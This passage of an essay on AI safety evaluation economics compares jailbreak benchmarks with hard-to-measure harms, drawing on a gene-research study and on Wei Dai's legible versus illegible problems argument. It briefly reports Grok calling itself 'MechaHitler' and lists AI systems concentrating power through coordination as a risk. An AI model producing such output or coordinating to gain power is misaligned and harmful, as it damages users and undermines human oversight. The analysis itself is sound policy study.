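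Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three people to choose a mountain earned anything from it, seeing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although groups still explored less. When only the first person earned anything, seeing a ruby made no difference.

### How far research on genes applies to AI

The third part of the study tests for the same effect in the search for genes that cause human diseases. Scientists have more than 19,000 genes to choose from. In 1982, scientists studying Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of one kind of cholesterol, found a moderately promising gene and concentrated on it. They did not identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999. Scientists studying Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found nothing promising at first, so they searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

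Hoelzemann and colleagues compared thousands of diseases, using a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. According to the paper's summary, diseases whose best gene up to 2000 was only moderately promising were 16 percentage points less likely to see a breakthrough after 2000 than diseases whose early genes all looked poor. The paper's full-sample results show a smaller difference of 10.5 points, with breakthroughs coming about 1.7 years later. The difference was 16.5 points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, and too small to distinguish from chance among the quarter with the most.

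Diseases may differ in ways that affect both the early findings and the later ones. To deal with this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to study a gene earlier if laboratory mice have a version of it, because the work is cheaper. If many of these genes happen to be moderately promising for a disease, scientists are more likely to find a moderate gene first. This method gives a drop of 60 percentage points, which is hard to take at face value. The comparison group includes diseases where scientists had already made a breakthrough, which was bound to widen the gap. A disease with many moderate genes may also have fewer excellent ones to find. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the experiment is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists.

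In AI evaluation, an existing jailbreak benchmark is like the ruby, because it offers a researcher a dependable, publishable result. Someone who tries to measure dependence may spend two years and fail. If the attempt succeeds, every other evaluator can use the method without repeating the work. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite research showing that scientific projects that come second get about 79 percent as many citations as those that come first, so a researcher loses little by letting someone else explore first.

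But a good measure of dependence wouldn't replace the jailbreak benchmark the way a better gene replaces a worse one, because the two harms are separate. Success is also fairly clearly defined in the gene study, whereas nobody knows whether a good measure of dependence can be found. A company with a single budget can avoid free-riding among its own teams by assigning one of them to explore, but free-riding is still a problem between companies, because each would prefer another to pay for the search.

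Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend broad public mapping projects, like the Human Genome Project, and sometimes delaying the release of moderately promising results. Mapping projects suit AI better than delays do. Withholding a working benchmark would deprive buyers of a comparison they can use today, and in the researchers' model, a group does best when it has the information and someone still explores. A government or an industry fund could pay several groups to try to measure neglected harms, and publish their failures so that others don't repeat them.

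### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that work on a measurable harm can make a catastrophe more likely, not just use up money. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to release a system until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure or easy to overlook, so they may release the system anyway.

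If leaders are waiting for the legible problems to be solved before they release an AI system, solving those problems lets them release it sooner and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that working on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for people who worry about human extinction. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

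An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a company plans to release a powerful system in 24 months, when its engineers expect to fix the last legible problem, and researchers have a 2 percent chance each month of solving an illegible one. They have about a 38 percent chance of solving it before release. If extra staff fix the legible problem in 18 months and the company releases the system then, the chance falls to about 30 percent. But if the company would have released the system after 18 months anyway, the extra staff make it safer without reducing the time researchers have to solve the illegible problem.

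The argument therefore depends on whether unsolved problems delay releases. Several commenters on the post doubt that they do. One notes that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another thinks it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because of flaws in the document describing how the model should behave, so improving that document makes the model safer without bringing its release forward. A third answers that companies may be releasing their current systems only because they aren't very dangerous yet. Wei Dai responds by limiting the claim to problems that would hold up a release. That makes the argument sounder but narrower, and evaluators would have to find out which problems those are.

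Other replies defend work on legible problems directly. Problems often become legible when researchers can demonstrate them in real systems, which is also when experiments can make the fastest progress, so it would be an odd time to abandon them. Some legible problems may also have to be solved before the illegible ones can be. Wei Dai attributes a version of this view to the researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that learning to align today's models builds the skills needed for more capable ones. Dai replies that there may be even less legible problems that deserve the effort more. One commenter suspects that many neglected problems "will have been neglected for good reason", and fears that Dai's argument will draw scarce talent into fruitless work.

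Wei Dai's follow-up, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, gives examples that make that fear easier to judge, including the danger that AI systems will concentrate power by coordinating very well, and the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. Economists could at least study the first. It is much harder to say what evidence would show that the second had been solved or was never a serious problem.

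Legible problems differ from measurable harms. Any parent can understand dependence on a chatbot, even though it is hard to measure. Most policymakers would not understand the grader gap, which is measurable. The argument is also weak for harms that people already suffer. Closing an error gap helps people whom existing software misclassifies, whether or not it makes a future system arrive sooner.

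A first rough estimate of how many users are dependent on a chatbot can turn a vague worry into something a board of directors has to discuss. The twentieth refinement of a jailbreak benchmark can't do that, and it may remove the last objection to a release. Wei Dai similarly argues that people who have made a problem legible should consider moving to another one instead of following their institution's momentum. As one reply points out, legibility comes in degrees, so the right moment to move will rarely be obvious, and it will probably come before the people who built the first measure want to stop working on it.

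### Signs that a priority is sound or distorting

Outsiders usually can't check an evaluator's guesses about the size of each harm, but they can often see how the evaluator behaves. A company that puts measurable harms first for good reasons should show most of the signs in the middle column of this table.

| Condition | Sign that the priority is rational | Sign that it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| More work on the scored harm still pays | The last round of work clearly reduced the harm | Scores have been near the maximum for a year, and the team is the same size |
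| The budget responds to results | The company said in advance when it would move staff, and it has moved some | The budget is divided in the same way every year |
| Someone has estimated the unscored harms | The plan gives a range for each one and explains the guesses | The plan leaves them out or counts them as zero |
| The company explores cheaply before it dismisses a harm | It has run interviews or pilot studies, and reports those that failed | It says that no good measure exists, but has never tried a rough one |
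| Results can change a decision | A written threshold would delay a release, and one has | Nobody can name a decision that a result has changed |
| Evaluators know what their tests miss | They plant known failures and report how many the tests catch | They treat a clean result as proof that the harm is absent |
| Work on the scored harm also reduces an unscored one, if the company says it does | A study measured both harms before and after the work | The company only assumes the link, or cites a correlation between models |
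| Somebody pays for exploration that benefits everyone | A shared fund or regulator supports work on neglected harms | Every company runs the same few benchmarks and waits for the others |
| Passing the tests is not enough for a release | Whoever approves the release must also respond to the listed unmeasured risks | The release follows as soon as the last score is good enough |
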